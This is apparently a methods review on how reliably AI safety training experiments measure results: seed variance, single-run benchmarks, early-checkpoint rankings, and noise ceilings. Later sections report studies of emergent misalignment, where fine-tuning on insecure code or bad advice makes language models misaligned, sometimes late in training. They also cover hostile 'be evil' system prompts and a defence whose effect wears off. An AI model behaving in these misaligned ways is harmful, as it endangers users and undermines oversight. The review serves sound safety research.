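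Safety studies rarely redraw the training data. Fraser and colleagues, Lyu and Rahmani, and Chang and colleagues all changed the post-training seed but kept the same examples. If Bouthillier and colleagues' finding applies to safety training, the spreads from these experiments understate how much a method's results would vary across different samples of safety examples. Training each run on a new random 90% of the examples would capture part of this variation without extra training, though each model would learn from slightly less data.

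### What one run per method can support

One run per method gives no information about the spread between runs, so the researcher has to take a standard deviation from other work. If a single result has a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the difference between two single results has a standard deviation of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±9.5 points.

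A measured gain of 15 points would therefore be hard to explain by chance, but a gain of 5 points would be well within the margin. If both methods start from the same named base model, only the post-training spread of 2.1 points applies, and the margin shrinks to ±5.8 points.

The result depends almost entirely on which standard deviation the researcher borrows. Lyu and Rahmani's 0.17 points would give a margin of ±0.5 points, and the 4 points estimated from Fraser and colleagues' widest case would give ±11 points. All three figures come from safety or harmfulness tests on fine-tuned language models. Researchers who borrow one should explain why their training is similar to the source's and check whether their conclusion still holds with a larger value.

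### Borrowing a standard deviation from smaller models

Chang and colleagues' results at three model sizes give little support for measuring the spread on small models and applying it to large ones. At each size, they post-trained three base models from the same data recipe with four seeds each, making twelve models.

| Model size | Average non-refusal rate (%) | Lowest and highest of twelve models (%) | Range (points) |
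|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4 | 74.6 to 80.5 | 5.9 |
| 300 million | 70.3 | 63.5 to 77.5 | 14.0 |
| 1 billion | 49.1 | 46.2 to 51.9 | 5.7 |

The range across the 150-million-parameter models would have estimated the range at the largest size well, but the range across the 300-million-parameter models would have overstated it by a factor of about 2.5. With only three base models at each size, these ranges are rough, and the differences between them may be due to chance. They show no steady trend to extrapolate to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

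Madaan and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that their estimates of spread may carry over to models trained for longer. In their ten 7-billion-parameter runs, the spread stayed fairly constant as performance rose. But they tested only one model size, and only on abilities such as answering science questions or writing code. The spreads were also small, at 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and 1.11 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Chang and colleagues found a larger pretraining spread of 2.7 points on jailbreaks, so using a spread from an ability benchmark could make a safety result look more certain than it is.

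The standard deviation also depends on the average rate. If models fulfil 1% of harmful requests on average, that rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so a standard deviation measured on models that fulfil half of the requests will probably be too large for them.

A reasonable compromise is to repeat whichever stages the researcher can afford on the large model and use small-model estimates only for the rest. Suppose a researcher post-trains the large model three times and finds a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combining this with the small-model estimate of 2.7 points for pretraining gives √(2.7² + 1.5²), or 3.1 points. The pretraining part of this figure still relies on small models.

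### A benchmark with 104 single runs

Some studies spread their budget over many models and datasets and train each combination once. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations.

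The benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items. The score for each kind is how far fine-tuning moved the model's misbehaviour rate from its original value towards 100%, where 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. A model's overall score is the average of these shifts over the 13 datasets.

The error bars come from redrawing the test items 300 times and recalculating the scores, so they cover uncertainty about the items but not about training. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the separations between models as lower bounds on the total uncertainty. They say they used single seeds because of the cost of computation.

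The missing variation can't explain the largest differences between models. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Each score averages 13 separate fine-tuning runs, so one lucky seed can't change it much. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.04 (taken from Fraser and colleagues' widest case, on a somewhat different scale), the difference between two models' scores would have a margin of about ±0.03.

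Four models in the middle of the ranking have similar scores: 0.236 for Qwen3-8B, 0.220 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.217 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B. By the published error bars, only the two Gemma models are tied, but with the borrowed training variation, none of the gaps between neighbours in this group is clear.

Repeating the training would probably not overturn the main finding, that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on eight standard questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Redrawing the test items for a single model typically produced a difference of 0.07. That comparison again leaves out training variation, but by a rough calculation, results would need to vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.11 in every behaviour to produce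 differences of 0.28 by chance.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on harmless answers to the same prompts, using the same seed. Sharing a seed doesn't rule out training randomness as the source of differences between a model and its control, although they argue that it does, because each procedure still produced only one of its possible results. But the broad result doesn't depend on this argument, because the controls' overall scores stayed close to zero.

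Studies like this could estimate the missing variation without repeating everything. Retraining ten of the 104 combinations with a second seed would add about 10% to the fine-tuning compute. Pooling the differences within the ten pairs would give one standard deviation for the whole benchmark, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Chang and colleagues checked their pretraining in a similar way, pooling the spread of three runs from each of 25 recipes. Pooling assumes that the combinations vary by similar amounts, so the ten should include several models and datasets but leave out Qwen3.8-27B. Its behaviour hardly changed under any dataset, so its repeats would make the typical spread look too small.

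## When does a short run rank methods as full training does?

Researchers can also save compute by stopping runs early and ranking the methods on the results so far. This works fairly well for comparing pretraining datasets on ability benchmarks, where low-compute experiments put about 80% of pairs of datasets in the same order as full training. No published study appears to have measured how often it works for safety training.

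### Score, gain and order

An early result might predict a method's final score, the size of its gain, or only its rank among the methods. Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of four safety methods, A to D, and one with no safety method (E). The table gives invented harmfulness rates a quarter of the way through training and at the end.

| Method | Early rate (%) | Early rank | Final rate (%) | Final rank |
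|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| C | 27 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| D | 33 | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| E (none) | 38 | 5 | 26 | 5 |

The early rates are 5 to 14 points higher than the final ones, so they predict the final scores badly. They are also inaccurate about the gains over E, since A's shrinks from 18 points to 11 while B's grows from 14 to 15. They predict the order of the methods better, with only two pairs changing places (A with B, and A with C).

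Decision accuracy is the share of method pairs that early results rank in the same order as the final results. Five methods form ten pairs, so if the early results rank eight of them correctly, decision accuracy is 80%. Guessing would give 50% on average.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each method's early and final rank:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Some papers instead report Kendall's tau, which is twice the decision accuracy minus 1 when there are no ties. Here that is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60.

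None of these figures measures regret, which is how much worse the chosen method's final result is than the best available. A researcher who picked A on the early result would end up with a harmfulness rate of 15% when 11% was available, a regret of 4 percentage points. Fully training the two methods that ranked highest early on would have avoided it.

Evidence from general machine learning suggests that gains are harder to predict than final scores. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tried to predict results on individual mathematics problems in 18 post-training runs that started from two small language models. Signals available before training, such as a larger model's success rate on the problem, captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variance in final accuracy for the two models, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains. The final score reflects what the model could already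 do, so a signal can predict it without predicting much about the effect of training. A safety comparison across several base models has the same problem. A base model that starts out harmful may look harmful both early and late under any method, which would inflate the correlation between early and final scores.

### Same step, different learning rate

A finished short run and an early checkpoint can disagree at the same step because the checkpoint's learning rate is still high. On a cosine schedule that falls to zero, the rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is

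½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T))

leaving aside warm-up, the opening steps in which the rate climbs to its peak. A quarter of the way through a long run, the rate is still 85% of its peak.

Much of a model's improvement can come as the learning rate falls. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that loss, the prediction error that training is meant to minimize, drops sharply once the learning rate starts to fall. *EvoLM* (2025) compared complete runs on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general benchmarks and in mathematics.

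Measuring methods before training ends can worsen all their results without changing their ranking. *ZEMA* (2026) relies on this to compare two optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into weight updates. It warns that its mid-run figures aren't comparable with those of finished runs, but compares the two optimisers at each checkpoint because they follow the same schedule.

Comparing methods at the same step partway through training is fair for that step, but it may not predict their final ranking. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned and compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate falls. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) suggests this happens because one method may tolerate a high learning rate well and lead until the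 rate drops, while another may benefit more from the late fall.

The rankings of other training choices seem to depend less on when they are measured. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) ranked warm-up lengths just before the learning rate fell and again afterwards. The length that ranked best before the fall also ranked best afterwards in 22 of 30 cases, and in five of six when the fall began at the latest point tested.

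The risk that a short run misranks methods therefore depends on how the methods differ. An unfinished schedule probably harms the results of two sets of safety examples about equally if they are used with identical settings, but it may harm the results more or less for a defence that adds a penalty to the loss or needs its own learning rate.

Completing each short run removes the mismatch in learning rates, but it can't show how longer training would change the ranking. In Wen and colleagues' finished runs, the optimiser Muon was consistently best when models trained on less data relative to their size, but the optimisers Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the compute-optimal amount of data.

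Branching lets a researcher get finished short runs and a full-length run from the same training. The researcher keeps the learning rate constant in the main run and copies the weights whenever a finished model is needed. The rate then falls to zero on the copy, while the main run continues unchanged. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach to train a family of language models. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* found that lowering the rate over less than 20% of the steps can match a cosine schedule. In a 100,000-step run, a branch with 5,000 steps of falling rate would add 5% to the compute.

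### Ranking 25 datasets with cheap runs

The most extensive test of low-compute rankings compared recipes for pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of the 25 recipes that Chang and colleagues later used. They defined the correct order by the largest models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three finished runs per recipe. Ranking the recipes with models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, put about 80% of recipe pairs in the correct order.

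In *DataDecide*, intermediate checkpoints predicted the final order of the recipes as well as finished models trained with the same compute. This doesn't contradict *EvoLM*, which compared scores rather than orders. The *DataDecide* recipes at each size shared a learning-rate schedule, so an unfinished schedule could lower all the scores without changing their order much.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same amount, but the compute needed varied enormously between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the order was predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the full-size runs used. On BoolQ, predictions were hardly better than guessing until they came from checkpoints of the full-size runs. It isn't known which of these benchmarks a typical safety measure resembles.

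Magnusson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how widely the recipes' scores spread and how little repeated runs vary. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by dividing the gap between the best and worst models by the standard deviation over a run's last few checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variance in decision accuracy, but neither part was a useful guide alone.

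They also trained 20 models to compare this checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation with the variation between seeds. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints at the end of one run also varied more between runs with different initial weights or data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A safety researcher with a single run could therefore use checkpoint variation as an early warning of seed variation, though this relationship was measured on ability benchmarks.

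Two of Heineman and colleagues' remedies need no extra training:

- Averaging each run's scores over recent checkpoints improved early decisions at almost every step, though it doesn't replace extra seeds.
- Scoring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, raised decision accuracy from 68% to 95% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The safety equivalent might be the probability of a refusal. But a model can begin with an apology and then comply, so researchers would have to check that such a score tracks actual behaviour.

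### Very small learning rates

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to DataDecide's use of the same training settings for every dataset, because the best settings differ between datasets and a developer would tune them to the chosen data. In one of their experiments, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a web dataset that differed in how strictly repetitive text was removed.

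They therefore ranked 23 data recipes by a larger model's loss, after tuning its learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. They looked for small runs that reproduced this order. At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with the larger model's. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92.

To test early checkpoints, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) on each recipe for about 11,000 steps. They compared how the recipes ranked at several checkpoints with how they ranked on finished, tuned GPT2-Large models (774 million parameters).

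- With a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, at most a hundredth of the standard rate, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95 by step 3,000, or 27% of the run.
- At standard rates, rankings generally kept improving as training continued, so stopping early cost more.
- At step 1,000, halfway through the warm-up, rankings were notably worse at every learning rate. When a pilot experiment cut the warm-up from 2,000 steps to 200, the checkpoint at step 1,000 did about as well as later ones.

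A calculation for a single training step suggests why small rates help. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on the test text by roughly

−ηa + ½η²b

The term a measures how well the direction that reduces loss on the training data matches the direction that reduces it on the test text. The term b depends on how the loss curves along the training step. When the learning rate η is tiny, a dominates, and Wang and colleagues found that it ranked datasets almost identically in small and large models. At ordinary learning rates, b also matters and can reverse the ranking.

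Very small learning rates also reduced the variation between seeds. But they are too slow for full training, so a model trained this way may never become fluent enough for a refusal test to be informative. In safety fine-tuning, such a small learning rate might barely change the refusal rate. The technique looks more promising for ranking safety datasets by a loss, such as the loss on example refusals, than by the trained models' behaviour.

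### What must hold for safety measures

DataDecide and Wang and colleagues' study both rank pretraining datasets by abilities or loss. Several conditions would have to hold before a safety researcher could expect similar results:

- The safety measure needs room to move at the early checkpoint. If every model still fulfils nearly all harmful requests, or already refuses nearly all of them, the early order is mostly noise.
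- The differences between methods must be large compared with the variation between runs.
- The remaining training must affect the methods in similar ways. A behaviour that appears only late in training would break this condition.
- The early model must go through the stage that produces the behaviour. A checkpoint from pretraining needs safety training of its own before its refusals mean much.

Results from before post-training can be misleading even for measures of ability. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained with a constant learning rate did best after fine-tuning on example answers, although models whose learning rate fell had done best before it.

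The closest safety studies track individual models through fine-tuning and don't test whether early results rank methods correctly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured harmfulness and compliance with requests after each epoch of fine-tuning on the Alpaca data. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. An early checkpoint may therefore be a good guide to later results on one measure but not the other. *Safety for Whom?* also tracked harmful answers and refusals across epochs, and considers some disagreements between these two measures more likely to come from floor and ceiling effects than from opposite trends in safety.

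A direct test for pretraining data would take fairly little compute. Magnusson and colleagues' collection includes intermediate checkpoints, and Chang and colleagues have already measured jailbreak results for the finished models from all 25 recipes. Giving one early checkpoint from each recipe the same safety training and tests would take about 800 H200-hours, at about 32 per model, or 2,400 with three pretraining seeds per recipe.

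### The ceiling set by noise

An early ranking can look poor simply because both sets of results are noisy. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between methods, not from chance. It limits the correlation that a researcher can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(early reliability × final reliability)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, even perfect agreement produces an observed correlation of only √0.35, or about 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, decision accuracy is then only about 70%.

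In Chang and colleagues' safety results, the data recipe explains 49% of the variance in non-refusal rates, so a single model measures its recipe with a reliability of 0.49. Averaging k independent runs raises a reliability of r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.74 for three models built on separate base models. If early results were as reliable as final ones, the correlation between one early run per recipe and the average of three full runs could be at most √(0.49 × 0.74), or 0.60. Given the uncertainty in the 49% figure, this maximum could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.78.

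The ceiling helps a researcher decide whether to add seeds or use a later checkpoint. An observed correlation of 0.55 against a ceiling of 0.59 means that the early ranking matches the final one nearly as closely as seed noise allows, so more seeds would help most. A correlation of 0.25 against the same ceiling implies a true correlation of about 0.42. In that case the researcher needs a later checkpoint, because the methods really do rank differently early in training and more seeds won't change that.

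The formula assumes that chance affects the early and final results independently. This assumption fails when both come from the same run, because a lucky seed can raise both scores. The observed correlation can then overstate how well a new early run would predict the final order. This may inflate the results of Heineman and colleagues' early-stopping test, which compares partly trained models with the same models at the end of training. Comparing early checkpoints from some seeds with final models from other seeds avoids the problem.

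The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations, and reliabilities estimated from a few methods are rough. Dividing an observed correlation by its estimated ceiling can even give a value above 1.

### Testing an early checkpoint before relying on it

A research group that compares many safety methods on the same base model can find out whether early results are good enough for its purposes.

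1. Choose at least ten methods similar to those the group expects to compare later, and train each to the end with at least three seeds. Save checkpoints at fixed steps after the warm-up. To test short runs instead, finish a branch from each of those steps.
2. Measure every checkpoint with the same safety tests and prompts. Treat harmfulness and over-refusal separately, because one may settle earlier than the other.
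3. At each checkpoint, rank the methods using one seed and compare the result with the average final scores from the other seeds. Repeat this with each seed in turn. Record the decision accuracy, the rank correlation, the regret and the noise ceiling.
4. Before looking at the results, decide what counts as acceptable. For example, the group might require 90% decision accuracy among pairs whose final harmfulness rates differ by at least 5 points. Choose the earliest checkpoint that meets the standard and after which every later one meets it too.
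5. Test that checkpoint on new methods that played no part in choosing it, again with full runs and several seeds. Don't move the checkpoint after seeing these results.

With few methods, a short run can match the full-training ranking by luck. A random order of five methods ranks at least 80% of the pairs correctly about 12% of the time, compared with 0.8% for ten methods. Choosing among many checkpoints makes a lucky match more likely, so the last step needs new methods.

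The validation requires 54 full runs, with three seeds for each of the twelve methods in the first stage and the six in the last. If the chosen checkpoint comes 30% of the way through training, each later run saves 70% of its compute, so the group needs about 77 later runs to save as much compute as the validation used. That makes sense for a team that screens methods continually or already has the full runs from earlier work. Training all the methods to the end would take far less compute for a single paper that compares three.

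## What can an early checkpoint miss?

An early checkpoint can miss harmful behaviour that appears only late in training, and it can make a defence look lasting when further training would undo it. This can happen even when early and final checkpoints rank other methods similarly, because early scores can't distinguish a method that will fail later from one that won't. Early results can also look too good if researchers report whichever checkpoint scored best, since part of that score is luck.

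### Misalignment that appears late

The clearest language-model example is emergent misalignment, which the EMERGE benchmark measures. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not arise when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

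In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when the harmful behaviour appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They used two seeds for 11 models and one for the other. Each run lasted about 40 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every few steps.

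To measure misalignment, they had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The gap in the table is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so a larger gap means more misalignment. The last two columns give the last checkpoint without a significant gap, and how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had gained by then.

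| Model | Seed | Final gap | p-value | Last step without a significant gap | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | <0.001 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | <0.001 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | <0.001 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | <0.001 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | <0.001 | 28 | 87.2% |
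| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 1.34 | 0.205 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 0.010 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100 | 0.34 | 0.192 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | <0.001 | 32 | 100% |

Two models showed the effect on both seeds and three on one seed only. The other seven never showed it.

Stopping DeepSeek-V3.1's training at step 8 would have saved 80% of the compute. By then the model had learned nearly all of the task and showed no sign of harm elsewhere, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the data was harmless. They also could not have learned whether a defence against emergent misalignment worked, because there was no misalignment to prevent at that step.

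Schreiber and Goldstein present the same result as good news, since a developer who stops at step 8 gets a model that has the skill but not the misalignment. Tests of the step-8 model are good evidence for a developer who plans to release that model, but they are poor evidence about how it will behave after another 32 steps of training.

### Not significant is not the same as safe

To find the last safe checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of the run until they reached one where the gap had a p-value of at least 0.05. A high p-value can mean that there is no gap or that the test was too imprecise to detect one.

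For DeepSeek-V3.1, the first explanation is convincing. On seed 100, the measured gap itself stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base case is much weaker. Its final gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.89 points. If the test was equally precise at step 36, any gap below about 1.7 points would have counted as safe. Yet Qwen3-235B's final gaps, which counted as clear misalignment, were only 1.02 and 1.21 points. DeepSeek's step 36 checkpoint may have been nearly as misaligned as its final model, even though it counted as safe.

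Searching backwards also makes the harm appear to start later than it does. Suppose a real gap stays the same over five checkpoints, and each test has a 70% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one misses the gap is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and the search would label that checkpoint safe.

A safer rule is to accept a checkpoint only if it and every earlier one pass the margin test that Krishnamachari recommends for claims of no loss. The chosen step then needs testing on new seeds. For example, stopping Qwen3-235B at step 20 would have looked safe on seed 100, but on seed 200 every checkpoint after step 12 had a significant gap.

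### Significant on one seed only

A result can be significant on one seed and not on the other even when the two results don't differ significantly from each other. The three inconsistent models therefore don't prove that the seed decides whether misalignment emerges.

Llama-3.1-70B's gap on seed 100 was 0.99 points, almost identical to the 1.02 points that counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B, but it missed the threshold because the estimate was less precise. Llama's two gaps differ by 1.07 points. If both Llama estimates are equally precise, that difference has a standard error of about 0.72 points and a p-value of about 0.14. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's two gaps differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.5.

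Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected, gives stronger evidence of a seed effect. Its gap was +0.33 points on one seed (p = 0.057) and −0.37 on the other (p = 0.038), where the model trained on insecure code was the better aligned of the two. The two gaps differ by 0.70 points (p ≈ 0.005). This result deserves some scepticism because the comparison was picked out of eleven, and all these rough calculations treat a model's completions as independent.

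The negative gap also shows a limit of the p-values. Each gap compares one run on insecure code with one run on secure code, so it includes chance differences between the runs, but the p-value accounts only for chance variation in the completions. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain gaps of 3 or 4 points, but they might explain a gap of 1 point on one seed, as in Qwen3-30B-Base.

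### Other measures and hostile prompts

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. Truthfulness got worse in 13 combinations of model and seed, and the sentence completions got worse in 7. Both got worse in only 5 of the 15 affected combinations, so a checkpoint that passes one test can fail the other.

The timing differed between seeds here too. For Llama-3.1-70B on seed 200, the last checkpoint without a significant loss of truthfulness was step 32, when the model had learned 93% of the task. On seed 100, it was step 12, when the model had not yet learned any of the task. Stopping early could therefore avoid the loss and still keep most of the task learning on seed 200, but not on seed 100. These steps are approximate because they were chosen using the same rule based on p-values.

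A checkpoint can also behave well under one prompt and misbehave under another. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) telling them, for example, to be evil. With that prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the model trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Stopping early had therefore prevented most of the increase over the secure-code model.

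The early-stopped Qwen3-235B model looked safe on ordinary prompts, but across three hostile prompts it gave 43% to 48% misaligned completions. That is close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the model trained on secure code. A safety test of an early checkpoint should therefore include the attacks that the finished model will face.

### How the timing depends on the training

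Misalignment can also appear early in training. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and much earlier than with insecure code. Eleven had at least one checkpoint without a significant gap, but none had one after step 4. By then, the training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the timing depends on how closely the training data resembles the behaviour the test measures. Bad medical advice is already about harming people, whereas insecure code is only indirectly related to the test's questions.

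Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a closer link between learning and misalignment when they fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on several kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss.

This seems to conflict with the DeepSeek-V3.1 result, possibly because the two studies measure progress differently. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code results use a skill score, which can reach its maximum while the loss is still falling. If the relationship between loss and misalignment is logarithmic, halving a small loss adds as much misalignment as halving a large one, so much of the harm could occur while the loss curve looks almost flat. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

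Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to learn the task without the side effect. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules and searched for pairs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. On 24 questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100, which looks like a real exception. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it was only 1.5 to 4.1 points. Sampling 100 answers to each of the 24 questions couldn't make up for having so few questions.

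Model size doesn't determine the timing either. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect on both seeds only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters. They found no effect from training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on insecure code, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

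The learning rate matters as well. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but the gap in alignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. Very small learning rates worked well for ranking pretraining datasets, but a run that used them to screen safety data could learn the task and still show only a quarter of the harm.

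### A defence that wears off

Early results can also make a defence look better than it is. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) proposed a defence against emergent misalignment. The method first identifies 20 features of a model's internal activity that increase or decrease misaligned behaviour, then penalises any change in those features towards misalignment during fine-tuning.

They tested the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned for one epoch to give incorrect financial advice. Without the penalty, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts rose from 0% to about 40%. The strongest penalty kept this share to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. A version that also froze the model's later layers reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. These effects are large, and the main experiment used three seeds.

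When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They tested several explanations. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent the return, so those layers were not essential to it. The misalignment disappeared when they restored the original model's internal activity at the penalised layer while the trained model wrote its answer. They conclude that training had produced the same effect through other features at or before that layer. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty kept misalignment lower, which supports this account.

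Running more seeds for one epoch would not have revealed the problem, because every run would have stopped too soon. Testing after every epoch, as Fraser and colleagues did for harmless fine-tuning, would reveal it. A defence that has to survive fine-tuning by other people should be tested over at least as much training as those people are likely to do.

### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

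The robust accuracy of adversarially trained image classifiers on test images often peaks and then falls as training continues, even though the classifiers keep getting better at resisting attacks on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%.

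The table gives their results for four datasets and two kinds of attack. One kind limits the change to each pixel, and the other limits the total size of the change to the image. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Per-pixel limit: best (%) | Final (%) | Total limit: best (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
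| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The loss ranges from about 1 point to more than 30, while the adversarially trained models described earlier had standard deviations of less than 1 point between seeds. The choice of checkpoint can therefore matter far more than the choice of seed.

Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over the standard method. Most of that apparent advance came from stopping early, since the published figure was from the early checkpoint that did best on the test images. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they chose a checkpoint for the standard method in the same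 way, using the same network and attack, its robust accuracy was 57.7%.

Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for overfitting. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak robust accuracy. Two forms of image augmentation reduced the decline, but neither produced a better final model than early stopping did. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, labelled by another classifier, mostly prevented the steady decline, but robust accuracy then varied widely from epoch to epoch, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

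Later work still treats robust overfitting as a current problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it again on CIFAR-10, where it was severe at the usual perturbation size and milder at a quarter of that size. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews attempts to reduce it, including smoother training objectives and changes to how the most harmful adversarial examples are used. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists it as a known weakness of adversarial training and describes using large amounts of synthetic images as arguably the most effective way to improve robustness so far. Robust accuracy is therefore still hard to interpret when a paper doesn't state how it chose the checkpoint.

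### The best checkpoint is partly the luckiest

Early stopping creates a new problem if researchers choose the checkpoint by its test score. Every score is partly luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. The table shows this effect when the checkpoints are equally good, their scores are independent and the noise follows a bell curve. Both columns are in units of the standard deviation of a single score.

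| Checkpoints compared | Average advantage of the best score | Standard deviation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 |

Suppose a model fulfils 20% of harmful requests at every checkpoint, and each test uses 200 fresh prompts. Each score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. The lowest of ten scores will average about 15.6%, which looks like a 4.4-point improvement over a baseline tested only once, even though the underlying rate is the same.

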